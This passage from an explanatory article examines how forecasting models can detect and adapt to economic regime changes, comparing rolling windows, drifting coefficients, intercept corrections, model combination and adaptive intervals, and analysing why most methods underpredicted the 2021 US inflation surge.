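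Policymakers already disagree about what the AI boom means for interest rates. Lenta.ru's *Экономисты предупредили о возможных ошибках в изменении ключевых ставок из-за бума ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report on the bulletin, says that the Federal Reserve's chair, Kevin Warsh, expects AI-driven productivity to allow lower rates without more inflation. According to Asianet Newsable, Beth Hammack, who heads the Cleveland Fed, thinks data-centre construction is adding to price pressure and says that rates may have to rise.

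Aldasoro and colleagues report a median estimate that AI will raise annual productivity growth by about 0.5 percentage points. If quarterly productivity growth, at an annual rate, varies independently around its trend with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the average gain would take 100 quarters, or 25 years, to reach two standard errors. Productivity statistics alone therefore won't identify a change of that size in time to be useful.

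Labour data move sooner but are ambiguous. From 2023 to 2025, unemployment rose by an average of 0.75 points in countries well prepared for AI and stayed flat in the others. The two groups differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that AI caused the rise. If AI did cause part of it, a detector that treats higher unemployment as a sign of recession will give more false alarms than it did in the past. Aldasoro and colleagues also cite a study that used a language model to read companies' earnings calls and found that nearly 80% of firms indicated plans to automate more of their production. Earnings calls may reveal such plans well before they affect employment, though firms don't always do what they tell investors.

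### Setting the threshold

The right limit depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a false alarm costs as much as c months of using the wrong model, and true changes come every L months on average. The expected cost per month is then roughly

c/γ + ln(γ)/(I·L)

The first term is the cost of false alarms and the second is the cost of delay. Their sum is smallest when

γ = c · I · L

If a false alarm does as much harm as two months of delay, changes come every ten years and each is a shift of one standard deviation, then γ = 2 · 0.5 · 120 = 120 months, so one false alarm every ten years is a sensible choice. If a false alarm does as much harm as ten months of delay, perhaps because it leads to rebuilding the main model, the best γ is 600 months and the delay given by the formula rises from 9.6 months to 12.8. If someone can investigate an alarm easily, so that a false one does only as much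 harm as half a month of delay, γ falls to 30 months and the delay to 6.8. The formula overestimates the delay, but this hardly affects the choice of γ, because for a shift of this size the error is nearly the same at every γ.

Delay may also become more expensive the longer it lasts. Halme and Koivunen describe a version of the CUSUM for costs that compound, as financial losses can. It adds a constant, ln(β), to the evidence at every step, where β is the factor by which the cost of delay grows each period. With β = 1.1 and a shift of one standard deviation, this lowers the CUSUM's allowance from 0.5 to about 0.4, so the sum climbs faster.

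An analyst can use different limits for different decisions. Michaillat's algorithm has two, and in the simulation the first warning came about a month after a recession began and the final one after nearly five months. A forecaster could respond to the first by checking the data and widening the published ranges, which is easy to undo. *nowcasting recession risk* gives examples of more consequential responses, such as a firm pausing an investment project or a central bank halting a series of rate rises. If inflation is still high, a central bank that stops because of a false alarm may later have to raise rates further, so it has good reason to wait for stronger evidence.

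## How can a model adjust to a change?

An analyst who believes the economy has changed still has to decide which information to keep using, and every method of adjustment relies on an assumption about which information is still useful. Rolling windows rely only on the assumption that recent data are a better guide than old data. Other methods rely on stronger assumptions: that coefficients move gradually, that recent errors will continue, that some past period resembles the present, or that at least one of several models suits the new regime. Adaptive conformal inference changes the width of the range around the forecast but not the forecast itself.

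### Dropping or down-weighting old data

With a rolling window, the analyst fits the model to only the last R months and drops the oldest month whenever a new one arrives. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that even when the analyst knows when a break occurred, it is often better to include some data from before it, because an estimate from only a few observations is noisy and the older data reduces the noise.

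Suppose the analyst wants to estimate a mean, the noise has a variance of 1, and there are four observations since the break. The average of those four has an expected squared error of 1/4, or 0.25. Adding four older observations cuts the part due to noise to 1/8, but pulls the average halfway towards the old mean. If the mean moved by 0.5, the pull is 0.25 and the total error is 0.125 + 0.0625, or 0.19. If the mean moved by 2, the pull is 1 and the total error is 1.13. With n new observations, m old ones and a shift of d,

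error = 1/(n + m) + (m/(n + m))² · d²

The error is smallest when old observations make up a share 1/(2·n·d²) of the sample, where n is the number of new observations and d is the size of the shift, as long as that share is below 1. For a shift of 0.5 and four new observations, the best share is half, or four old observations. Adding 400 old observations instead would bring the error back to almost 0.25. With 24 new observations, the best share is 8%, or about two old observations.

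Pesaran and Timmermann prove similar results for regressions whose inputs are independent of the noise. Data from before the break are more useful if the break was small, few observations have arrived since, or the noise was smaller before the break than after. *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks* reports that in autoregressions, the best window also depends on whether the break raised or lowered persistence.

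The formula is hard to apply because it needs the size of the shift, which is hardest to estimate soon after a break, when old data could help most. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) concludes that no fully satisfactory procedure seems to exist. In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, a method that estimated the best share directly usually did slightly worse than using only the data after the estimated break. Inaccurate estimates of the break date were part of the problem. When a small break came after observation 25 of 100, the average estimate was 16.

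They also tried methods that don't require a break date. One tests many starting dates and keeps the one that gave the best forecasts over the last quarter of the sample. Another averages the forecasts from all starting dates. Averaging worked particularly well for a small break in the effect of a predictor. For a large break, estimating the date first worked better. When there was no break, either method raised the squared error by 2–3% compared with using the whole sample.

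A more recent approach keeps a long window until it clearly conflicts with recent data. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) gives an example with 500 observations and a break in the middle. The average of all 500 fits the last 250 worse than the average of those 250 alone, and the extra squared error is a quarter of the squared difference between the two halves' averages. The method drops the older half if this extra error exceeds a threshold. If the break is too small for that, the older half stays in the sample and biases the forecast.

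*Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (Djogbenou, 2026) gives a method for choosing the estimation window in factor models. The method compares each candidate window's forecast with one from a longer window in which the coefficients may follow a straight line over time, and picks the window whose forecast is closest. The theory assumes smooth change. Under that assumption, the error in the estimated coefficients has one part that shrinks like 1/√R and another that grows like R/T, where R is the length of the window and T is the length of the full sample. In simulations, the method substantially reduced the mean squared forecast error.

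A forgetting factor λ avoids the sharp edge of a window by giving an observation that is k months old a weight of λ^k. For a simple mean, this amounts to

new estimate = λ · old estimate + (1 − λ) · latest figure

*High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* reports that such weights are close to the best choice when parameter changes are small and frequent. The table compares windows and forgetting factors when the noise has a variance of 1 and the mean shifts once.

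| Method | Share of the shift still missing after 12 months | After 24 months | Extra squared error in a stable economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data (480 months before the shift) | 98% | 95% | 0.002 |
| Rolling window of 39 months | 69% | 38% | 0.026 |
| Forgetting factor of 0.95 | 54% | 29% | 0.026 |
| Rolling window of 12 months | 0% | 0% | 0.083 |
| Forgetting factor of 0.8 | 7% | 0.5% | 0.111 |

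The extra error looks small here because the model has only one parameter. It grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a 12-month window is too short for a regression with ten inputs. As a compromise, *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* suggests choosing the inputs using the whole sample and estimating their coefficients on more recent data.

Both methods make forecasts worse when nothing has changed or after an outlier. One reading that is 10 points too high raises the average of a 12-month window by 0.83 points for a year, and the average jumps again when that reading leaves the window. Both methods also discard data from old regimes. If high inflation returns after twenty calm years, a model fitted to a ten-year window will have used no data from the earlier high-inflation period.

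### Letting the coefficients drift

A time-varying-coefficient model treats change as part of the economy's normal behaviour:

y(t) = x(t)′β(t) + ε(t), with β(t) = β(t−1) + η(t)

Each month, the coefficients β change by a small random amount η. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) explains that estimating a separate set of coefficients for every month would be hopeless, but the simplest version of this drift assumption adds only one new parameter, the variance of η, which the data can help to estimate.

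The Kalman filter updates the coefficients as each figure arrives. If the only coefficient is a mean, the rule is

new estimate = old estimate + K · (outcome − forecast), with K = P/(P + σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, and P is the variance of the analyst's uncertainty about the mean just before the figure arrives. P rises each month because the mean may have drifted, and falls when the figure arrives. Suppose σ² is 1 and the mean typically drifts by 0.1 points a month, a variance of 0.01. K then settles at about 0.095, and the filter gives the same estimates as a forgetting factor of 0.905. If inflation's mean jumps by 4 points, the estimate is still 1.2 points too low a year later. With a drift variance of 0.1, K is 0.27 and the gap after a year is only 0.1 points, but the estimate also moves by more than a quarter of every random error.

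The filter's advantage over a forgetting factor is that it lets some coefficients drift faster than others. It also tracks how uncertain they are. As with regime probabilities, charts of smoothed coefficients make the method look quicker to adjust than it was.

The drift assumption suits slow change better than sudden breaks. An analyst who estimates the drift from a long calm sample will get a value near zero, and the coefficients will hardly respond to a real break. Stevanović describes a version that allows drift only around a suspected break date. Earlier work found that this version beat rolling windows when the forecaster had some idea of the date, but in 2021 it moved the coefficients the wrong way.

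With several coefficients, the filter can also change the wrong one. It divides each error among them according to each coefficient's uncertainty and the size of its input. If an intercept and a slope are equally uncertain and the slope's input is 4, the slope moves four times as much as the intercept, even if only the intercept has changed. The next forecast may improve, but forecasts will be off when the input changes. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* notes that the filter becomes unwieldy with many inputs.

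### Correcting the forecast

Intercept correction leaves the fitted model as it is and adds recent forecast errors to its output. It assumes that whatever caused those errors will last. Take the earlier autoregression, 0.4 + 0.8·y(t), after true mean inflation has risen from 2% to 6%. Its last error was y(t) − 0.4 − 0.8·y(t−1), and adding this to the next forecast gives

y(t) + 0.8·(y(t) − y(t−1))

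The 0.4 cancels out, so the forecast no longer heads back towards 2%. *Forecasting* recommends the same idea under the name "differencing". Differencing removes the part of a model most exposed to shifts in the mean.

The last error also contains noise, though, with a standard deviation of 0.53 and therefore a variance of 0.28. The uncorrected forecasts are 0.8 too low, so their mean squared error is 0.28 + 0.64, or 0.92. Adding the last error removes the bias but doubles the noise variance, so the mean squared error is 0.56. Adding the average of the last four errors instead reduces it to 0.35. If the mean had never moved, the uncorrected forecasts would have a mean squared error of 0.28, and the corrections would raise it to the same 0.56 and 0.35.

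Longer forecasts are harder to correct safely. An analyst can add 0.8 to the intercept itself, which makes the long-run mean 6% and corrects every horizon at once. But the model also multiplies any noise in the correction. If the last error was 0.53 too high by chance, that noise raises the twelve-month forecast by about 2.5 points.

Corrections are often the only option for someone who uses a pretrained model through an interface and can't retrain it. Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, tested corrections on fixed models of this kind, mostly outside economics. A correction that cut the error by 7.5% on one benchmark raised it by 5.2% on another. They also applied corrections to the official day-ahead forecasts of electricity demand in seven European zones. Where the official forecast was already very accurate,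 two kinds of correction raised the mean squared error by 102% and 85%.

A correction can also fail after a real break. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) simulated two processes whose persistence fell from 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.2 and 0.1. Correcting for past errors worked well before the break, when errors tended to repeat, and it reduced the squared error by about a quarter over the whole sample. After the break, it increased the error by 11% or 21%, depending on the version, because past errors were now of little use in predicting the next one.

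All these corrections need errors from the new regime. A forecaster who expects a shock but hasn't yet seen its effects can borrow errors from elsewhere. *Volatility Forecasting Using Similarity-based Parameter Correction and Aggregated Shock Information* (2024) calls this a discretionary correction, as opposed to an automated one based on the model's own recent errors. In one example, forecasters measured the proportion by which their model had missed the Great Recession and adjusted its spring 2020 forecasts by the same proportion. The software package documented in *postshock* (2026) borrows from other series that have already been through a similar shock.

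Stevanović corrected an inflation model's forecasts by adding errors from the 1970s. The corrected forecast for h months ahead is the model's current forecast plus e(h), the error the model made h months ahead during a reference episode. The result depends heavily on which episode is used. To reduce this dependence, Stevanović also averaged the errors over 96 starting months from 1973 to 1980, but some of those months came before a fall in inflation, so errors of opposite sign partly cancelled. If the new shock turns out to be unlike the old one, or never arrives, the correction only makes the forecasts worse.

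### Borrowing from similar periods

Similarity weighting applies the same idea to the whole fit. The analyst picks a variable z that describes current conditions and gives each past month t a weight that depends on how close its z was to today's value, z(T):

weight(t) ∝ exp(−½ · ((z(t) − z(T))/b)²)

The bandwidth b sets how quickly the weight falls. Suppose z is the growth rate of the oil price, today's value is 40% and b is 20 points. A month with 40% growth gets a relative weight of 1, one with 20% gets 0.61, one with no growth gets 0.14, and one with a 20% fall gets 0.01. The weight doesn't depend on the date, so a month in 1974 can count for more than last month. Windows and drifting coefficients, by contrast, need new data from an old regime before they can return to it. Goulet Coulombe's housing model worked similarly when mortgage rates rose in 2022, putting large weights on 1981,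 but nobody had to choose the variable.

A very large b gives every month the same weight, while a small b gives weight to only a few months. In Stevanović's application to US inflation, 61 years of monthly data were equivalent to only about 33 observations after weighting, few for estimating three parameters.

The method makes forecasts worse if z is the wrong variable. Oil prices can rise because of an embargo or because the world economy is booming, and inflation may behave differently in each case. A volatile z also makes the forecasts unstable. If oil-price growth falls from 40% one month to −20% the next, the past months that had the most weight lose almost all of it, and the forecast relies on a different set of episodes.

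### Combining models

An analyst who isn't sure which adjustment is right can run several models and average their forecasts, giving more weight to models that have done well lately. After every outcome, the standard rule multiplies each model's weight by exp(−η · loss), then rescales the weights to add up to one. The loss is the size of the model's latest forecast error, and η sets how quickly the weights respond to errors.

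This rule is slow to adjust when the best model changes. Suppose model A's forecasts are off by 0.2 points each month, model B's are off by 0.5, and η is 0.5. Each month, B's weight relative to A's shrinks by a factor of exp(−0.15). After ten years, it is about fifteen billionths of A's. If the economy then changes and their errors swap, B's weight takes another ten years to catch up with A's.

The fixed-share rule prevents this by moving a small share α of the total weight back to an equal split before each update. With K models, the new weight is

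v(t) ∝ [(1 − α)·v(t−1) + α/K] · exp(−η · loss)

If α is 0.02, B's weight in the example never falls below about 7%, and it overtakes A's 15 months after the swap instead of 120. The drawback is that about 7% of the forecast always comes from the worse model in the first ten years.

*Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adapts this rule to forecasts several months ahead. The best model may change before the outcome of a long forecast is known, so the rule moves the weights closer to equal for longer horizons. With three models and α at 0.02, each model's minimum weight is 0.7% one month ahead, 7% twelve months ahead and 13% two years ahead.

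The fixed-share rule comes with a guarantee that holds for any sequence of bounded outcomes, even in an unstable economy. It limits how much larger the combined forecast's total error can be than that of the best sequence of models, chosen in hindsight with a given number of switches. If α is well chosen, the limit grows roughly as

η·n·h + ln(K·n)/η

for n outcomes and forecasts h months ahead. With 215 months, forecasts twelve months ahead and η at 0.5, the first term alone is 1,290. If a typical miss is 0.3 points, the total error over those months is only about 65. The formula leaves out constants, but the guarantee is clearly too loose to be much comfort with this little data. The case for the rule has to come from how it performs.

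Combining models has other limits. If the models forecast inflation of 2%, 2.5% and 3% and the outcome is 7%, no weighted average of those forecasts can come close. Weights estimated from a short record are noisy, which is why a plain average often beats weights designed to be optimal. Adding a poor model also does some harm, because it takes a share of the weight.

Kim and colleagues used a similar rule to decide how far to trust their corrections. Their pool contained the original forecast, a correction fitted once and a correction that kept updating. Across 28 pairings of a benchmark and a forecasting model, the change in error relative to the original forecast ranged from a 0.15% increase to an 11.5% reduction. The combination also lowered the error in all seven electricity zones, including those where single corrections had made the forecasts much worse.

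The method did worse when the data were later revised. Kim and colleagues had the corrections learn from provisional demand figures, then scored the combined forecast on the final ones. It beat the official forecast in only four of the seven zones, because the corrections had all picked up the bias in the provisional figures and no set of weights could remove it. Learning from the final figures restored the gains in all seven zones, even with a 30-day delay, though GDP revisions take much longer.

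### A test on UK inflation

Chen and colleagues tested a combination of this kind on monthly UK inflation, using around 90,000 individual price quotes a month. For each of 11 categories of goods and services, they calculated the share of prices that had not changed and summarised the distribution of the changes. A year of these statistics gave 1,452 inputs to a gradient-boosting model. They combined its forecast with those of a second gradient-boosting model, which used 36 economic and financial series, and a simple statistical model, which used only past inflation. They refitted all three models on rolling ten-year windows and forecast inflation 1 to 24 months ahead.

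| Compared with the simple model | 2015–2019 | 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Microdata model | Worse at all 24 horizons | Better at 23 of 24, by up to about 40% |
| Economic and financial series | Worse at all 24 horizons | Better at 19 of 24, by 10.5% on average |
| Fixed-share combination | About equal (average gap of 1.2%) | Better at all 24, by 16% on average |

Errors here are mean absolute errors. Before 2020, the combination was no more than 9% worse than the simple model at any horizon. For forecasts six months ahead, the average weight on the microdata model rose from 0.21 before 2020 to 0.41 afterwards. For twelve months ahead it rose only from 0.32 to 0.36, and at the longest horizons it fell slightly. A single gradient-boosting model given all the inputs did worse than the combination of three separate forecasts. Its error was about 20 percentage points higher before 2020 and 4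 points higher afterwards, which Chen and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

This is good evidence that adaptive weights can protect a forecaster from a model that does badly in calm times while still using it later. It is weaker evidence for the value of microdata, because adding the microdata model to the other two reduced the error after 2020 by only 2.9% on average. The gains also came largely from one episode, the fall in inflation in 2023–24, and neither the microdata model nor the simple one had predicted the rise before it.

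Hindsight may have helped as well. The weights depended only on outcomes known at the time, but Chen and colleagues chose which models to include using a test on results from 2007 to November 2024. A forecaster in 2019 couldn't have run that test and might have rejected the microdata model because of its record up to then. Including it would have done little harm, since before 2020 it barely changed the combination's average error.

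### Widening the intervals

A forecaster can also allow for model error by publishing a wider range. Conformal prediction builds such a range from past errors. If 90% of the model's past errors were smaller than 1.2 points, the 90% interval is the forecast plus or minus 1.2. This works if the next error comes from the same distribution as the past ones, which is no longer true after a regime change.

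Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct the interval as outcomes arrive. Let a be the target miss rate, here 10%, and a(t) the rate used to set the interval at date t. After each outcome,

a(t+1) = a(t) + g·(a − miss(t))

where miss(t) is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. The step size g sets how fast the method reacts. If g is 0.05, a miss lowers a(t) by 0.045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.005. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss, and a(t) stays level only if the interval contains the outcome nine times in ten.

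From this rule, Gibbs and Candès derive a guarantee that needs no assumptions about the economy. If a(t) starts at a, then after T outcomes the actual miss rate differs from a by at most

(1 − a + g)/(T·g)

The limit shrinks to zero as T grows, but slowly. With ten years of monthly data and g at 0.05, it is about 0.16, so the guarantee allows a miss rate of up to 26%. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 for daily share prices. With 120 monthly outcomes, that value makes the limit larger than 1, so the guarantee allows any miss rate.

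The guarantee also applies only to the average over time. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as weaker than the guarantee of ordinary conformal prediction for stable data. An interval that contained every outcome in nine calm years and missed every outcome in one year of crisis would have exactly the right coverage over the decade. The guarantee doesn't limit the interval's width either. In the example with g at 0.05, three misses in a row take a(t) from 0.10 to −0.035. The interval is then infinite for seven months, even though each of those months counts as a hit.

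In practice the method often does better than the worst case. Gibbs and Candès tested it on the daily volatility of share prices, using a model refitted to the previous five years. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, ordinary intervals failed badly in the 2008 crisis, while the adaptive ones kept coverage close to 90% over two-year stretches. They showed results for four of twelve shares, chosen because the ordinary method had clearly failed on them, but report that the adaptive method did well on all twelve. Coverage varied much more when they measured errors without dividing each one by the volatility forecast. Kim and colleagues found that adaptive intervals scored better than fixed ones on 13 of 14 benchmark pairings and in all seven electricity zones, although they were wider on the benchmarks.

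Adaptive intervals are worse than fixed ones when a run of misses is only bad luck, because they widen unnecessarily and are slow to narrow again. They also need each outcome soon after the forecast, but a year-ahead forecast can't be checked for a year. Gibbs and Candès leave open how to handle such delays.

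## Why did adaptive methods miss the 2021 inflation surge?

US consumer prices rose 7% in the year to December 2021, a four-decade high (Furman 2022). Almost nobody had forecast it. Stevanović's study applies ordinary models, adaptive models and corrections borrowed from the 1970s to the same data, so it shows which kinds of adjustment would have helped.

### What forecasters expected

In December 2020, Federal Reserve policymakers' median forecast for core inflation in 2021 was 1.8%, on the price index that the Fed targets. The actual figure was 4.5%, according to the Chicago Fed's *Forecasting Inflation During the Pandemic* (2025). Economists at Allianz, an insurance company, had considered a return to 1970s-style inflation as early as October 2020. Allianz's *Inflation* nevertheless forecast 1.6% inflation for 2021 and gave a 15% probability of persistently high inflation.

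The first high inflation figures of 2021 changed forecasts little. Furman cites a survey of 36 private forecasters that May, in which the median forecast for core inflation was 2.3%. A reprint of the essay, the South China Morning Post's *US inflation hits 39-year high*, adds that the group put the chance of inflation above 4% at 0.5%. In December 2021 the Fed's policymakers expected core inflation of 2.7% in 2022, but it was 4.7%.

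The International Monetary Fund's (IMF) forecasts had the same problem in many countries. Koch and Noureldin (2024), in *How we missed the inflation surge*, found that the IMF revised its forecasts too little as new information arrived. In the working-paper version, Koch and Noureldin (2023) also found that the IMF underestimated core inflation by more in advanced economies that had announced larger stimulus packages in 2020. The size of those packages was known in advance, but the result depends on a few large economies.

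### Four ways to get 2021 wrong

Stevanović used the January 2021 data vintage, which ends in December 2020, to forecast inflation for each month of 2021. Inflation, measured as the monthly rise in the consumer price index (CPI) expressed as an annual rate, averaged 6.93% over the year.

The benchmark was an ARMA model, an autoregression with an extra term for last month's surprise. Fitted to data from 1960 to 2020, it was

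y(t) = 0.49 + 0.86·y(t−1) + ε(t) − 0.44·ε(t−1)

The model's long-run mean is 0.49/(1 − 0.86) = 3.5%. Inflation was not far from that at the end of 2020, so the model's forecasts for all twelve months were between 3.4% and 3.6%. The mean was well above the Fed's 2% target because the sample includes the 1970s, but the many calmer years in the sample kept it far below the inflation that followed.

The Markov-switching model includes a high-inflation regime but gave it a negligible probability in December 2020, and its average forecast was 3.29%. The possibility of a later switch raises the forecast of such a model only slightly. In the earlier example with regimes of 2% and 6%, if the economy is certainly in the low regime now, its chance of being in the high one averages 10% over the months of the next year, which raises the average forecast from 2% to 2.4%.

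The model with drifting coefficients did worst, at 1.73%. Its suspected break date was January 2020. Prices fell during the first lockdowns in the months that followed, so the model adjusted towards lower inflation just before inflation rose.

Stevanović also averaged the forecasts of five machine-learning models: three penalised regressions, a random forest and a neural network. The models used about 128 economic series, including producer prices and the money supply, which had grown by about 25%. Their average forecast was 3.00%, falling from 4.65% for January to 2.07% for December. The extra inputs didn't help when the training data contained so few periods in which similar inputs had preceded high inflation.

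In December 2020, no break test on past inflation could have detected the coming surge, because there was no data yet from the new regime. To anticipate it, a forecaster would have needed other information, such as the stimulus packages or the disruption to shipping, and a view of how these would affect prices.

### Slow recovery during the year

Stevanović then refitted the models on each monthly data vintage from January to September 2021. The ARMA forecasts rose gradually but never went much above 5%, although inflation had reached an annual rate of 10.1% in June. They stayed low because, in the fitted equation, a one-point surprise raises the next month's forecast by 0.42 points (0.86 − 0.44) and the forecast for six months ahead by only 0.20. Refitting could not change these responses quickly, since it added eight months of data to the existing 732.

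The switching model's forecasts stayed between about 3% and 4% in every vintage. The drifting model reacted strongly from April, but only in its forecasts for the next few months, which then fell back quickly. The machine-learning models behaved similarly from May. In a separate exercise, Stevanović updated the drifting model with every new figure and had it forecast only one month ahead. Its average forecast for the year was 4.88%, still two percentage points too low.

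### Borrowing from the 1970s

All four corrections assume that 2021 would resemble the 1970s. The intercept correction uses errors from the year that began in February 1978, and its robust version averages errors over 96 starting months. The similar-period method refits the ARMA model on 1973–1980 alone, and the kernel method weights past months by oil-price growth.

The table compares the forecasts. The last column averages the absolute sizes of the twelve monthly misses, calculated from Stevanović's monthly figures.

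| Method | Average forecast for 2021 (actual: 6.93%) | Average monthly miss, in points |
|---|---|---|
| ARMA | 3.52% | 3.5 |
| Markov-switching | 3.29% | 3.8 |
| Drifting coefficients | 1.73% | 5.3 |
| Machine-learning average | 3.00% | 4.2 |
| Intercept correction | 6.83% | 2.8 |
| Robust intercept correction | 5.00% | 2.6 |
| Similar period | 6.19% | 2.1 |
| Kernel weights | 7.82% | 1.9 |

The intercept correction's annual average of 6.83% was only 0.1 points off, largely because its monthly errors cancelled out. It was 5.4 points too low in June and 4.9 points too high in August. A flat forecast of 6.93% for every month would have missed by less on average, at 2.3 points. Stevanović defends using the annual average, arguing that the question in early 2021 was whether inflation would be high over the year as a whole. That is reasonable, but the accuracy of the annual figure is not evidence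 that the method was precise.

The kernel method had the smallest monthly forecast errors, but its fitted equation has a long-run mean of about 14%. Its forecast for December 2021 was above 10% and still rising. When Stevanović repeated the exercise on later data vintages, volatile oil prices made the kernel forecasts unstable.

Stevanović also forecast eight other price indices with the same settings. The similar-period method came closest for five of them, the kernel method for two and the intercept correction for one. Because all eight indices rose in the same year for related reasons, these results are weaker support than eight separate successes would be. The kernel method also failed on two of the eight, both consumer indices. For the price index that the Fed targets, which includes food and energy, it forecast 3.19% when the actual figure was 5.96%, and for core CPI its forecast barely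 differed from the ARMA model's.

The switching model forecast inflation of 11.24% on the Fed's index, almost twice the actual figure, but its forecast for CPI was only half the actual figure. The two indices measure much the same thing, so the model's estimated regimes must be fragile.

### Did hindsight choose the 1970s?

A forecaster who knows that inflation surged in 2021 will naturally look for an earlier surge to learn from. By May 2021, the economists Larry Summers and Nouriel Roubini were already drawing parallels with the 1970s, as the French bank BNP Paribas reported. Stevanović, who had lived through hyperinflation in Yugoslavia, also used the 1970s for a forecast that month, and recalls that it was far higher than any other available then. But several high monthly figures had already come out by May, and the study's main forecasts assume that the forecaster made the same choice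 in December.

Other experts chose different historical parallels. In April, the White House's *Pandemic Prices* (2021) pointed to short bursts of inflation after the two world wars. Krugman, in *The macro equivalent of war?*, compared the 2021 stimulus plan to a medium-sized war and rejected the 1970s as a model for its effects. In July, Rouse, Zhang and Tedeschi (2021), in *Historical Parallels to Today's Inflationary Episode*, reviewed six American episodes since 1945 and preferred 1946–48, when shortages and pent-up demand had also pushed prices up. They concluded that inflation could decline quickly once supply recovered.

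However, inflation was also high in the post-war example that Rouse and colleagues used. It passed 20% in 1947, and the episode lasted more than two years. A forecaster who had borrowed errors from 1946–48 might therefore have predicted a surge too. The post-war and 1973–82 parallels differed more on how long the surge would last, and neither fits well. CPI inflation reached 9.1% in the year to June 2022, and core inflation on the Fed's index was down to 3.1% in 2023. Inflation fell more slowly than Rouse and colleagues had suggested, but much faster than in 1973–82. Stevanović's models couldn't have used the post-war example, because their data start in 1960.

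Stevanović's first reply to the charge of hindsight is that the signs of a supply shock were visible in December 2020. Oil prices were recovering about as fast as they had risen in 1973, and policy was very loose. Stevanović also reports that the New York Fed's index of supply-chain pressure was 4.0 standard deviations above its average. But nobody could have consulted this index at the time. *A New Barometer of Global Supply Chain Pressures* (Benigno, di Giovanni and colleagues, 2022) introduced it in January 2022 and estimated it on data up to 2021, so its value for December 2020 depends partly on what happened later.

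The figure of 4.0 is also hard to reconcile with Liberty Street Economics' *Global Supply Chain Pressure Index* (2023), which puts the peak at 4.3 a year later, after a dramatic rise during the recovery. The underlying shipping costs and business surveys were available in December 2020, so the argument still has some support, but less than a published reading of 4.0 would give it.

The second reply is that the exact dates hardly matter. Stevanović tried 56 windows for the similar-period method, and 34 of them gave forecasts between 5.5% and 8.5%. But all the windows start between 1970 and 1977 and end between 1978 and 1984, so this tests the choice of years within one inflationary period, not the choice of the period itself. The intercept correction is more sensitive to dates. Starting months from September 1977 to April 1979 give forecasts of 6–8%, but those in 1974 and 1975 give negative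 forecasts because a recession then brought inflation down.

The similar-period forecast is also sensitive to the choice of software. With the same model, data and window, it is 6.19% in one program and 7.69% in another. Stevanović attributes the gap to how the two programs search for the best-fitting parameters. The gap is more than half the size of the method's improvement over the ARMA model.

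The third reply is a test that forecasts 1979 inflation from data through December 1978, with the first oil shock as the reference episode. Inflation averaged 12.45% in 1979. The ARMA model forecast 8.00%, the similar-period method 9.08% and the intercept correction 12.92%. The kernel method forecast 7.71%, because oil prices were not yet rising fast at the end of 1978. This is the best of the three replies, since the reference episode was over before the forecast began. But the intercept correction was again accurate partly because its errors cancelled out. For August, for example, it forecast 25.8%, when inflation was 11.5%.

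### How many false alarms can a forecaster afford?

Inflation surged in both years that Stevanović tested, so any method that added a few percentage points to its inflation forecast would have looked good. A fair test would also include years when a forecaster would have wrongly expected 1970s-style inflation to return.

One likely case is the summer of 2008. Rouse and colleagues note that the price of oil had doubled in a year to more than $140 a barrel and that CPI inflation was above 5% for two months. A kernel based on oil-price growth would probably have put large weights on the 1970s shortly before the financial crisis pushed inflation down. The supply-chain index also rose in 2011, after an earthquake in Japan and floods in Thailand, and in 2017–18, during the trade dispute between the United States and China. Benigno and colleagues stress that these rises were small compared with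 the pandemic's. Core inflation stayed at roughly 1–2% throughout the 2010s.

The 2021 results give a rough idea of how often an alarm must be right. Suppose that when the alarm is false, the ARMA forecast is exactly right, so the correction itself becomes the error. Let G be the reduction in squared error when the alarm is right, as in 2021, and C the squared size of the correction. Correcting lowers the average squared error if the share of alarms that are right is above

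C/(C + G)

The intercept correction shrinks the ARMA model's miss from 3.41 points to 0.10, so G is 11.6. It adds 3.31 points to the forecast, so C is 11.0, and 49% of alarms must be right. The share is 39% for the similar-period method, 63% for the kernel and 22% for the robust correction, which adds only 1.5 points. The robust correction would be the safest choice for someone unsure of the parallel, although it looked the weakest of the four on the annual average. All four shares would be higher if the ARMA forecast were too high in calm years, as a mean of 3.5% would have been for most of the 2010s.

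### People who remembered the 1970s

Stevanović found that memory had a similar effect on households. From early 2021, people over 60 in the New York Fed's monthly survey expected higher inflation than those under 40 and were less uncertain about it. On this account, people put extra weight on the inflation they have lived through, much as the corrections put extra weight on the 1970s. Stevanović also cites a laboratory study in which even a simulated experience of past inflation changed participants' expectations.

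The survey can't separate the effect of memory from other differences between age groups. Schrager, of the Manhattan Institute, reported in 2021 that older Americans expected more than 5% inflation over the next year, while people under 40 expected about 3%. She noted that older people normally expect more inflation, though the gap had widened, and that they are more likely to live on fixed incomes. Fox Business' *Inflation expectations for next year surge to record high*, on the May 2021 survey, also lists people with a high-school education or less among the most concerned, though this group has no special experience of the 1970s. The New York Fed (2021) described the August rise, which took the median expectation to 5.2%, as broad-based across age and income groups.

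Household surveys also show what high expectations cost in calm times. The Chicago Fed compared year-ahead forecasts of CPI inflation, using the average absolute error in percentage points:

| Forecasts made in | Professional forecasters | Michigan household survey | New York Fed household survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2013 – February 2019 | 0.70 | 1.22 | 1.83 |
| April 2020 – December 2023 | 2.57 | 2.18 | 2.55 |

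In the earlier period, respondents to the New York Fed's survey overestimated inflation by 1.74 points on average. Over the whole decade, the professionals had the smallest errors. Households always expect high inflation, but that only partly explains why they did well after 2020. When the Chicago Fed subtracted each group's average pre-pandemic error, both household surveys still beat the professionals by about half a point. Households' expectations had started to rise in early 2020, while the professionals' fell.

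### Language models with and without a past

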